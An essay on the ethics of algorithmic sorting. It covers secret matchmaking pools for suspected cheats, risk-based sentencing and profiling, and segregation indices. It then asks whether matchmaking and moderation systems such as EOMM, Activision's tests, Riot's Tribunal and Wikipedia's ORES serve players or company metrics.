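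Hellman's theory also implies that a secret placement can demean someone who never learns of it. Critics doubt that demeaning a person is enough to wrong them. If an act takes away nothing the person has a right to and treats them no less fairly than others, it is unclear what they could complain about. The theory applies only weakly to cheats and abusers in general, because they have no shared history of subordination. It would apply much more strongly to the pool of players who had responded to racist abuse.

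### Treating people according to what they might do

In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Paul Zilly of stealing a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer and the prosecutor had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw a software forecast that Zilly was very likely to offend again, and sentenced him to two years in state prison. The forecast may have been correct, but a high risk of future theft does not make the theft he had committed more serious. Anyone who thinks a sentence should fit the crime has reason to object. The judge could defend the extra year only as a way to prevent crime, and that defense depends on whether a longer stay in prison does so.

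In *Against Prediction* (2007), the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that everyone who commits the same crime should face the same chance of arrest, whatever group they belong to. If police search 10 percent of one group and 2 percent of another, an offender in the first is five times as likely to be caught. Even if the searches are efficient, they treat the two offenders unequally.

Harcourt also argues that profiling can increase crime. Suppose one group of 10,000 people has 500 offenders and another of the same size has 300, so police move some of their searches from the second group to the first. The number of offenders falls by only 4 percent, or 20 people, in the first group, because its members have few other ways to earn money. It rises by 10 percent, or 30 people, in the second, because its members notice that police search them less. Searches now find offenders more often,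 but there are ten more offenders than before.

The example depends on how strongly each group responds to policing, which Harcourt admits nobody knows. Moskos doubts that street criminals weigh such odds, and suspects that drug dealers who lose couriers simply send more. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a response to Harcourt, argues that profiling is always efficient if police do it properly. Sapir, in *Against Prevention?*, accepts much of Harcourt's critique but thinks it applies equally to predictions that people make without a formula.

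Harcourt's remedy is to enforce the law at random. Moskos finds this hard to picture outside airports and traffic patrols, and pointless for officers in a district where everyone belongs to the same minority group. Random enforcement would be much easier in a game. A company that keeps recordings of its matches can review a random sample, so that two players who cheat equally often are equally likely to be caught.

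Companies can also argue that choosing someone's opponents is not a punishment. That is plausible for ARC Raiders, where the choice is supposed to make matches more enjoyable. It is less plausible when a suspect also stops earning progress, because that doesn't improve anyone's match.

### Choosing one's company

Nobody is obliged to play a game with strangers. Friends exclude other people whenever they form a private group, and a player who avoids people who shout at him does them no wrong. But many such choices can together produce a result that few people wanted.

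Suppose 100 peaceful and 50 aggressive players share a queue, and the peaceful players may move to a separate queue. Each peaceful player leaves when the share of aggressive players exceeds a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly between 30 and 50 percent. The aggressive share starts at 33 percent, so about 17 peaceful players leave. That raises the share to 38 percent, so 21 more leave, which raises it to 45 percent, so another 35 leave. The share is now 65 percent, and the rest leave. The two groups end up completely separated, even though all 100 peaceful players would have accepted a queue with 30 percent aggressive players.

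The economist Thomas Schelling described this process in neighborhoods with mild racial preferences. Arneson notes in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?* (2006) that such choices can together cause great harm even if, on some moral theories, none of them is wrong. If so, the responsibility falls largely on whoever sets the options. A game company, for example, decides whether to offer a second queue and can limit how far the groups separate.

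### When is "segregation" the right word?

In its descriptive sense, segregation is a matter of degree that sociologists can measure. One measure is exposure, the share of another group among the people an average member meets. In the earlier example of a sliding scale with equal numbers of players at each end, loose matching gave a peaceful player 12 aggressive strangers in every 100. Without sorting it would be 50. A standard index compares the two:

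1 − (0.12 / 0.50) = 0.76

An index of 0 means that the groups mix freely, and 1 means that they never meet. With much stricter matching, where only one in 3,000 strangers a peaceful player meets is aggressive, the index is above 0.999. The real game is probably more mixed, because most players fall between the extremes. Embark denies trying to fully segregate playstyles but gives no figure, though it could calculate one.

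The word also has moral connotations, largely because of the separation of Black and white Americans. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends integration because she sees this separation as itself a cause of injustice. According to New Books Network's *Elizabeth Anderson, "The Imperative of Integration" (Princeton UP, 2010)*, her book shows that innocent individual choices can't easily explain the extent of the separation. According to the Jesuit Social Research Institute, she argues that segregation cuts Black Americans off from economic opportunities, causes stigma and discrimination, and prevents the communication and accountability that democracy needs.

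Racial segregation applies to people from birth and affects their homes, schools and jobs, whereas a matchmaking pool affects one game and people enter it because of something they did. Few of the harms Anderson describes follow from playing with other aggressive players for half an hour. The third is a more serious concern on social platforms, where reducing the visibility of one political group's posts could leave its opponents unaware of its complaints.

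Contact also places a burden on people, and Anderson's argument leaves open who should bear it. In games it often falls on the targets of abuse, some of whom stop playing. If the targets belong disproportionately to one group, keeping abusers in the main pool can make the game less integrated.

The moral charge fits better when a pool's members can't work their way out. Byteside describes a pool in Nintendo's Super Smash Bros. that players called "For Glory Hell". People with bad ratings received no warning and gradually met only other disruptive players, who kept reporting one another. They were trapped, but they had not been divided by race or class. In the example of players who answer racist abuse, the separate pool would contain only people whom strangers had taken to be Black. "Segregation" would then be accurate in both senses, even though the company had sorted only by conduct.

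### When everyone has a rank

Some critics object more to sorting as a whole than to any one placement. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argue in *The Ordinal Society* (2024) that ranking and matching now organize much of life, including dating, borrowing and work. Because the rankings are based on what people have done, they can make unequal outcomes look earned. Fourcade (2021) connects this with a wider change in how societies think about what people are owed, with less emphasis on rights and social conditions and more on deservingness and individual behavior.

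The best reply is that large societies can't work without classification. The newsletter Programmable Mutter gives the example of wheat. Once a load belongs to a recognized category, strangers can trade it without trusting each other. Ranking can also include people whom cruder methods excluded. Fourcade and Healy themselves found that credit scores brought in borrowers whom lenders had turned away because of their group, though lenders then charged people according to their scores.

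*Every Relevant Detail*, a review of the 2024 book, asks whether the problem is the ranking or the underlying inequality. Some people attract more romantic interest than others, on or off an app, and nobody has a right to be equally desired. A racial hierarchy is unjust with or without a computer. If the loss is unpredictability in life, the remedy is to leave more to chance, as Embark does so that players meet people who surprise them. But more chance would not help someone whose low credit score reflects years of discrimination at work.

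### Three cases

| Question | Matching by playstyle | Secret pool for suspected cheats | Harsher prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is at stake? | The tone of half-hour rounds | Possibly weeks of bad matches in a game the player paid for | Safety, daily freedom and perhaps life after release |
| Did the person consent? | To the game, though not to the scale | At most to a general clause in the terms | No |
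| Is it secret? | The company explains the scale but hides the score | The player does not know about the placement | The prisoner knows the placement |
| How can the person leave? | Play differently or choose another game | Wait for the company to clear the account | Wait for officials to change it |
| Who gains? | Most players, though some fighters lose easy targets | Everyone outside the pool | Perhaps staff and people in lower-security prisons |

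Matching players by playstyle raises few objections if the scores are accurate. Players in both groups can benefit, and they can change groups. The objections would be stronger if Embark sold the scores to employers, who could judge people by them for something the game allows.

The secret pool is easier to defend if everyone in it cheats, because they broke a rule they had accepted and other players are better off. The remaining objection is that the company deceives them by continuing to sell them a service it has secretly made worse. If "accurate" means only that nine in ten suspects cheat, the tenth, who did not cheat, has a stronger complaint, because that player bears the whole burden of protecting the others.

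The prisoner has the strongest objection to being sorted, even if his risk score is right. He can't refuse the placement or leave, and research on federal and Californian prisoners suggests that higher security can make people more likely to be arrested or return to prison after release. Moving him to higher security may protect other prisoners now, but that justifies only the restrictions needed to protect them, because he does not deserve worse conditions for violence he has not committed.

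### Where the positions agree and divide

Schauer, Eidelson and Hellman all accept that people sometimes have to act on generalizations. Schauer claims only that generalizing is sometimes just, so his defense does not cover every accurate score. All three could probably accept a sliding scale in a game that players are free to leave, as long as the scale was not a proxy for something like race.

They disagree about whether sorting can wrong people without harming them. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that discrimination is wrong primarily because of its harmful effects, according to Schweitzer Online, a bookseller. If a secret pool gave suspects matches as good as everyone else's, he would have little reason to object, but Hellman could still find it demeaning. They also disagree about who should pay for past injustice. An insurer following Schauer's reasoning would charge the abused woman a price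 that accurately reflects her risk, while Hellman would count the abuse as a reason not to. Economists see a gain when a profile finds more offenders, but Harcourt would give up some of that gain so that equally guilty people face equal odds of being caught.

There may be no single answer to these disputes. Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people in several separate ways, such as by subordinating them, limiting their freedom to make their own decisions, or denying them a basic good. She defines a basic good as whatever a particular person needs to be an equal in their society and to be seen as one. An online game is not a basic good for most people, but it might be for someone who is housebound and whose friends are all in the game. An accurate placement that would merely annoy another player could cut that person off from their friends.

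## Does the system serve its community or the platform's metrics?

A system can sort people accurately but for somebody else's benefit. Alignment here means the match between what a sorter optimizes and what the people it governs would endorse after reflection. Those people include the players in a penalty pool as well as the players the pool protects. Reflection matters because what people do in the moment, what they demand on social media and what they would choose after trying the alternatives can all differ. Nobody can directly measure what people would endorse after reflection, so companies use figures they can count.

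| Objective | Why a company might use it | How it can improve while players are worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | People tend to leave games they dislike | Players stay out of habit, or to end a losing streak |
| Spending | It pays for the game | Software picks opponents who make players want better equipment |
| Fewer reports | Abuse leads to reports | The company hides the report button, or the targets of abuse leave |
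| Stated satisfaction | Players say what they think | Only those who stayed answer, and a majority may enjoy excluding others |

Counting detected offenses has similar gaps. In a study of voice chat in Call of Duty, Morrier and colleagues give the operator a reward of 1 for each player it catches being toxic in a match and subtract a cost, c, for each player it listens to, so the software should listen whenever the chance of toxic speech is above c. Under this rule, a threat and a mild slur earn the same reward. The cost could include the intrusion on people who did nothing wrong, but the researchers measure it by the volume of speech monitored. Because players are more often toxic when they have a friend on the team, the software will listen more to groups of friends, whether or not a stranger minds what they say.

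Retention and preference can conflict. Suppose 400 people are waiting for one-on-one matches. Half are strong players on a losing streak, who have a 10 percent chance of stopping for the day after a win and a 30 percent chance after another loss. The other half are weak players who have been winning and have a 5 percent chance of stopping either way. Strong players beat weak ones in nine matches out of ten.

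| Pairing | Strong players who stop | Weak players who stop | Total who stop | Players who prefer this pairing the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar skill | 40 | 10 | 50 | 330 |
| Strong against weak | 24 | 10 | 34 | 70 |

Software that minimizes departures picks the lopsided matches because they keep 16 more people playing, even though 330 of the 400 would rather not have had them. The weak players lose nine matches out of ten because they are the ones who will put up with it. Any system that optimizes only for retention tends to place the burden on the most tolerant people.

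### Engagement-optimized matchmaking

*EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) describes a systematic way to do this. Several of the researchers worked at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA), where the lead researcher was an intern. They started from the premise that a player's recent results predict whether that player will stop playing. In one popular EA game, 5.1 percent of players who had just lost three matches in a row stopped for at least a week, compared with 3.7 percent after three wins and about 2.7 percent after two losses followed by a win.

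One player's win is the other's loss, so the software has to consider both players. Suppose it pairs someone who has lost twice with someone who has won twice. If the first player wins, their chances of leaving are 2.7 and 4.9 percent respectively, or 7.6 in total. If the second player wins, they are 5.1 and 3.7 percent, or 8.8 in total. On these figures, the software keeps more players by matching the losing player with an opponent who will probably lose.

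The method has three parts, which a company can replace separately. A skill model estimates how likely each result is for every possible pair. A second model estimates how likely each player is to stop after each result, given that player's recent history. The expected number of departures from pairing players i and j is then

E(i, j) = the sum over win, loss and draw of P(result) × [chance that i stops + chance that j stops]

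Finally, a matching algorithm pairs everyone who is waiting so that the total of these numbers is as small as possible. It can do this quickly even though the number of possible pairings is enormous.

Chen and colleagues used the same formula to show when ordinary skill-based matchmaking is best. Suppose a player's chance of stopping depends only on the next result. If a win and a loss together drive away more people than two draws do, matching by skill keeps the most players. If two draws drive away more, matching by skill is the worst possible policy. If results don't affect who stops, random pairing does as well as any other method.

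To test the method, they built a simulation from 36.9 million one-on-one matches that 1.68 million people had played in the first half of 2016. They drew pools of 100 to 500 players, paired them by each method, and repeated this 10,000 times for each pool size. Here "stopping" meant playing no further match for eight hours. In pools of 200 or more, the new method kept an average of 0.7 percent more players than matching by skill did. In a pool of 400, it kept about 209 players instead of 207.

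According to the paper, the gain would compound to 15 percent over 20 rounds. But only about half of the simulated players continued after each round. If that rate held, only about two players in a million would last the 20 rounds needed to reach that gain.

With 100 players, matching by skill kept slightly more people than the new method did, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that chance plays a larger role in small pools. The result is still odd because the simulation used the same model to choose the pairs and to decide who left, which should have favored the new method. That design also meant the simulation could not test whether real players would behave as the model predicted. The paper reports no live trial, and it is not evidence that EA's games use the method.

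Chen and colleagues note that a company could replace retention with playing time or spending as the algorithm's goal. The pairing algorithm would work just as well, and players would see no difference in the menus. In *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, the operations research society INFORMS summarizes later work on a model that treats each match as affecting what players do next. The researchers argue that well-designed matching can keep people playing longer without sacrificing overall balance.

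### What Activision and Embark say they want

Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) is the most detailed public account of what a large game company's matchmaker is for. It covers matching by skill rather than conduct, but the question of whose interests count is the same. An announcement by Call of Duty (2024) ranks connection quality and waiting time as the two most important factors, ahead of skill. Activision concedes that it has no direct measure of fun, so it relies on how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, how matches end, and surveys.

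In early 2024, Activision loosened skill-based matchmaking for half of the North American players of Modern Warfare III and left it unchanged for the rest. Over a month, 90 percent of the players in the first group became less likely to return within 14 days, and only the most skilled tenth returned more. Quitting rose for 80 percent of players, and one-sided matches became more common for everyone. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024), the company did not tell players about the test. Telling them might have changed how they behaved, but not telling them gave them no chance to object.

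Random assignment makes this good evidence that looser matching drives people away. It is less certain that looser matching makes the game less enjoyable. Activision points out that players who quit more also report less fun, but a change can reduce quitting without making a match more fun, as in the example above, where the strong players stayed for easy wins they did not much like.

Activision also tested tighter limits on skill. Quitting fell for 90 percent of players and the weakest did better, but the strongest had a worse time. The company said it wanted balance and did not adopt the change. Since it declined a change that seemed to help most players, Activision does not simply maximize the number of satisfied players. It may have been protecting the top tenth from miserable matches, or it may value those players for other reasons. The paper gives no rule for weighing one group against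 another, and players had no say in the choice.

Embark Studios has two matchmaking goals for ARC Raiders, fairness and enjoyment. Fairness means matching people who are about equally likely to succeed in a round, for example by preferring squads of the same size. Enjoyment means matching people who are likely to have fun together, which Embark tries to do based on playstyle. It has published no figures for either goal.

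Embark uses its post-round survey to look for trends and make design decisions, not to place players in lobbies. This prevents players from using their ratings to pick opponents. But the software then has to infer what players enjoy from what they do, and someone who dislikes fighting but always shoots back can't correct the inference by saying so in the survey. Players can still change the system by complaining, as when Embark corrected how it counts self-defense.

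### What people demand, choose and rate

Call of Duty's next two years show how hard it is to say what players want. Many players had complained about skill-based matching, and in October 2025 the studio Treyarch announced that Black Ops 7 would by default give skill only minimal consideration, as PC Gamer's *Black Ops 7 will finally ditch aggressive skill based matchmaking* reported. According to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025), most playlists would use this "Open" matching at launch, and one "Standard" playlist would still treat skill as important.

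Within weeks, the Standard playlist moved to a more prominent tab, according to Pure Xbox's *Skill-Based Matchmaking Is Becoming More Prominent Again In Black Ops 7 Multiplayer* (2025). Insider Gaming inferred that people were choosing it despite the demand for open matching. Insider Gaming's *Modern Warfare 4 Beta Matchmaking Will Use ‘New System’* quotes figures that Call of Duty's social media account released in August 2026. For 80 percent of players, quit rates were 32.7 percent higher in Open matching than in Standard, and there were 59.2 percent more ratings of "Not Fun".

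In these figures, player retention and stated satisfaction agree, but both conflict with what players were demanding in public. The people who complained may have been mostly strong players, who gained from looser matching in Activision's 2024 test. Or players may dislike individual open matches but value the variety over a month, which a rating after one match would not capture.

The figures need care because players chose their own playlists, and people who picked Standard may differ from people who picked Open. The company also gave no starting rates. If 5 percent of Standard matches drew a "Not Fun" rating, 59.2 percent more would be about 8 percent, which sounds much less alarming. According to GamesRadar+'s *Modern Warfare 4 beta hasn't even started yet*, players cited a video maker's own tests to dispute the company's further claim that a newer system had shortened waits.

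Mahmoud, in *Call of Duty offers ‘clarity’ on new matchmaking system*, noted that the company had described this newer system's aims, such as better team balance and more variety, but had not released a full specification. When Modern Warfare 4 came out in October 2026, players again had to investigate for themselves. Highton (2026), in *Does Modern Warfare 4 Have SBMM or Open Matchmaking?*, first reported that the game had no open matching, then corrected himself after players found that some playlists seemed to use it, which the developers had not advertised. Players can hardly endorse a rule after reflection if they have to work out from their own matches which rule applies.

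On social platforms, the posts people engage with can also differ from the posts they say they want. In a 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm, published in PNAS Nexus, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts the algorithm chose for each participant with the newest posts from accounts the person followed, and asked participants about both. The algorithm favored angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Participants did not prefer the political posts it chose, and said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents.

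In the same study, ranking posts by what participants said they wanted, rather than by clicks, reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. A reader who wants less hostility might, on reflection, also want to hear from the other side.

### Letting players judge

A company can ask a community's members to decide cases instead of guessing what they would endorse. Riot did this from May 2011 with the Tribunal, in which League of Legends players voted on people with hundreds of reports against them. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes its safeguards. Riot removed names from the case files, limited how many cases a person could judge each day, set a minimum time for each, and let reviewers skip difficult ones. Reviewers later learned how the vote had gone.

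The Tribunal handled a very large number of cases cheaply. Riot at first paid reviewers in game currency for each vote with the majority, but later removed the payment. Blackburn and Kwak valued it at about two cents a vote and, assuming that half the votes earned it, estimated that the first year's 47 million votes cost about $470,000. Delay was a bigger problem, because other players had to put up with someone until enough reports and votes came in.

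Blackburn and Kwak wanted software to speed this up. They trained a model on the Tribunal's cases, using match statistics, reports and the tone of the chat. Given one case that ended in punishment and one that ended in a pardon, the model ranked the first as worse about 80 percent of the time. The figure was 88 percent for picking out players whom an overwhelming majority had pardoned and 75 percent for those whom an overwhelming majority had punished, so the model was most useful for clearing people quickly. Blackburn and Kwak considered that the more important task because a wrongly punished player may quit, while a wrongly pardoned one who offends again will probably return to the Tribunal.

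They also suggested that the model could replace the reviewers with little loss of accuracy, because Riot had said its staff agreed with the Tribunal about 80 percent of the time. That comparison fails because ranking pairs of cases correctly 80 percent of the time is different from deciding 80 percent of cases correctly. Reviewers pardoned only about 16 percent of the accused, so a rule that punished everybody would have matched about 84 percent of their verdicts. The model also learned to predict the Tribunal's verdicts, not the staff's, and Riot later put agreement between the two at 98 percent.

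The Tribunal gave players power over individual cases, but Riot wrote the rules and chose the penalties. The reviewers were volunteers, who may not have been typical players. The case file included nothing from the accused except what they had said during the matches. Many reviewers also disagreed with the people who had experienced the behavior, so even a system that copied the reviewers' verdicts perfectly would represent only part of the community.

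### Wikipedia, juries and written rules

Wikipedia's editors have more control over their tools. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia, launched a scoring service called ORES. Aaron Halfaker and Stuart Geiger described it in a 2020 paper. ORES estimated whether an edit damaged an article and, separately, whether the editor had meant well, so that other editors could treat a clumsy newcomer differently from a vandal. Volunteers on each language's Wikipedia labeled sample edits to train it. The code and error rates were public, and the people who built editing tools could choose their own thresholds.

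Because the workings were open, editors could find mistakes. Editors on the Italian Wikipedia noticed that ORES counted the word "ha" against an edit. The developers had listed it as informal laughter, but in Italian it means "has". Anyone could also ask the service how a score would change if, for example, the editor had no account. The foundation has since moved to newer models.

In 2021, Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker published a study of how such flags affected editors' decisions. Editors undid flagged edits more often, and the increase was largest for edits by established users. Without flags, editors had apparently watched newcomers and people without accounts more closely and missed damage by people they trusted. Flags also made other editors less likely to reverse the decision. This suggests that a score can make human judgment fairer, although the researchers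 warn that the effect depends on the setting. Such a system also needs a great deal of volunteer work, which a small language community may be unable to supply.

Both systems combine many people's labels into one standard, which can hide disagreement. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues presented in 2022, keeps the disagreement visible. The software learns how each person who labeled the training data tends to judge comments. A moderator then specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom half are women, and the software predicts each juror's verdict and takes a middle value. Replacing a mostly male jury with a balanced one may change the verdict on a comment that insults women. When the researchers asked moderators to choose juries, their choices changed 14 percent of the classifications.

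The method requires somebody to say whose judgment counts, so outsiders can dispute the choice. But the software predicts the jurors' votes instead of asking them, partly from facts such as their sex or race. This raises the same objection as sorting does, that it fails to treat people as individuals. The method also needs many labels from each person, along with personal information that a game company may have no good reason to collect.

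Language models offer a cheaper way to apply a community's standard, because they can work directly from its written rules. Deepak Kumar, Yousef AbuHashem and Zakir Durumeric tested this in a 2024 paper by giving a model the rules of 95 Reddit communities. In the median community, the model's decisions were 64 percent accurate, and 83 percent of the comments it flagged had broken the rules. Current models are much more capable, but even a better model can't apply moderators' unwritten standards.

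The main advantage over a trained classifier is that members can change a rule by rewriting a sentence. A game community could, for instance, allow swearing at oneself but ban telling a teammate to quit, and see the effect the same day. Members would still need to check samples for wrongful removals.

### When the majority wants someone gone

All of these methods assume that a community has a standard, but communities disagree, and a majority can be unfair. Suppose a game has 1,000 players, and 50 of them have an accent that the others find irritating. Moving the 50 to a separate pool raises the enjoyment of each of the other 950 by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowers the enjoyment of each of the 50 by 3 points. The gains add up to 190 points and the losses to 150. Average enjoyment rises, and the move would win a vote by a wide margin. If the company surveyed only the main pool, it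 would see none of the losses.

The definition of alignment does not settle this case, because it refers to what people would endorse and these people would endorse different things. Some of the 950 might change their minds if they imagined being sorted by their own voices, but others would not. If the company counts the 50 among the people the system governs, it cannot say the result is what "the community" wants. But deciding against the majority requires a principle that does not depend on votes, such as the rule that nobody should lose ordinary service because of an accent.

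Defenders of platforms reply that companies sometimes protect minorities better than communities do. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill for its misogyny, which the forum's own members would hardly have done. Blackburn and Kwak report that Riot's staff were less lenient than the Tribunal's reviewers, so the company may have protected targets of abuse better than other players did. A company can also apply one minimum standard everywhere, including where the targets of abuse are too few to win a vote or have already left.

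Companies protect minorities only as long as they choose to, and their software has wrongly flagged gay people's and Black people's ordinary speech as toxic. Dividing power between the platform and its communities would protect minorities more securely. The platform would set minimum rules that no community could vote away, including a ban on excluding people on certain grounds and a right to appeal to someone outside the community. Members would decide the rest, such as how much swearing to allow. Reddit already works somewhat like this, with site-wide rules above each subreddit's own, although its users did not write the site-wide rules.

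### Tests that outsiders can apply

Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, but they can check what it publishes, what it measures and who can change its decisions.

| Test | Call of Duty | ARC Raiders | League's Tribunal | Wikipedia's ORES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator publish what the system optimizes? | In detail for 2024, only in outline for the 2026 system | Two goals, without weights or measures | The voting process, but not how it graded levels of agreement | Yes, with code and error rates |
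| Does it report outcomes for the people sorted as well as the rest? | By skill level in 2024, but not for the pool of suspected cheaters | No published results | Riot said that about half of warned players reformed | Outside researchers can check public records |
| Can the people governed change the rules? | Only by complaining or leaving | Only by complaining or leaving | They decided cases, not rules | Editors write policy and label the training data |

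Wikipedia does best partly because it is a nonprofit that sells nothing to its editors, and partly because cheating is easier to see in an encyclopedia than in a shooter. A game company could not publish its cheat detector in the same way, but it could publish what its matchmaker optimizes, because knowing that the matchmaker favors close matches doesn't help players hide a cheat.

The most revealing evidence comes from cases where a company's metric conflicts with its players' wishes. Activision's 2024 tests suggested that loosening skill limits would drive players away, but Treyarch loosened them the following year after years of complaints. This is some evidence that player complaints can outweigh a metric. The later return toward stricter matching could mean that the company put the metric first again, or that players changed their minds after trying looser matching. The company could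 find out by giving consenting players a month of each system in random order, telling them afterward which was which, and asking them to vote. It would have to say in advance how it would weigh the weakest players' votes against the strongest players', and publish the result for each skill group.
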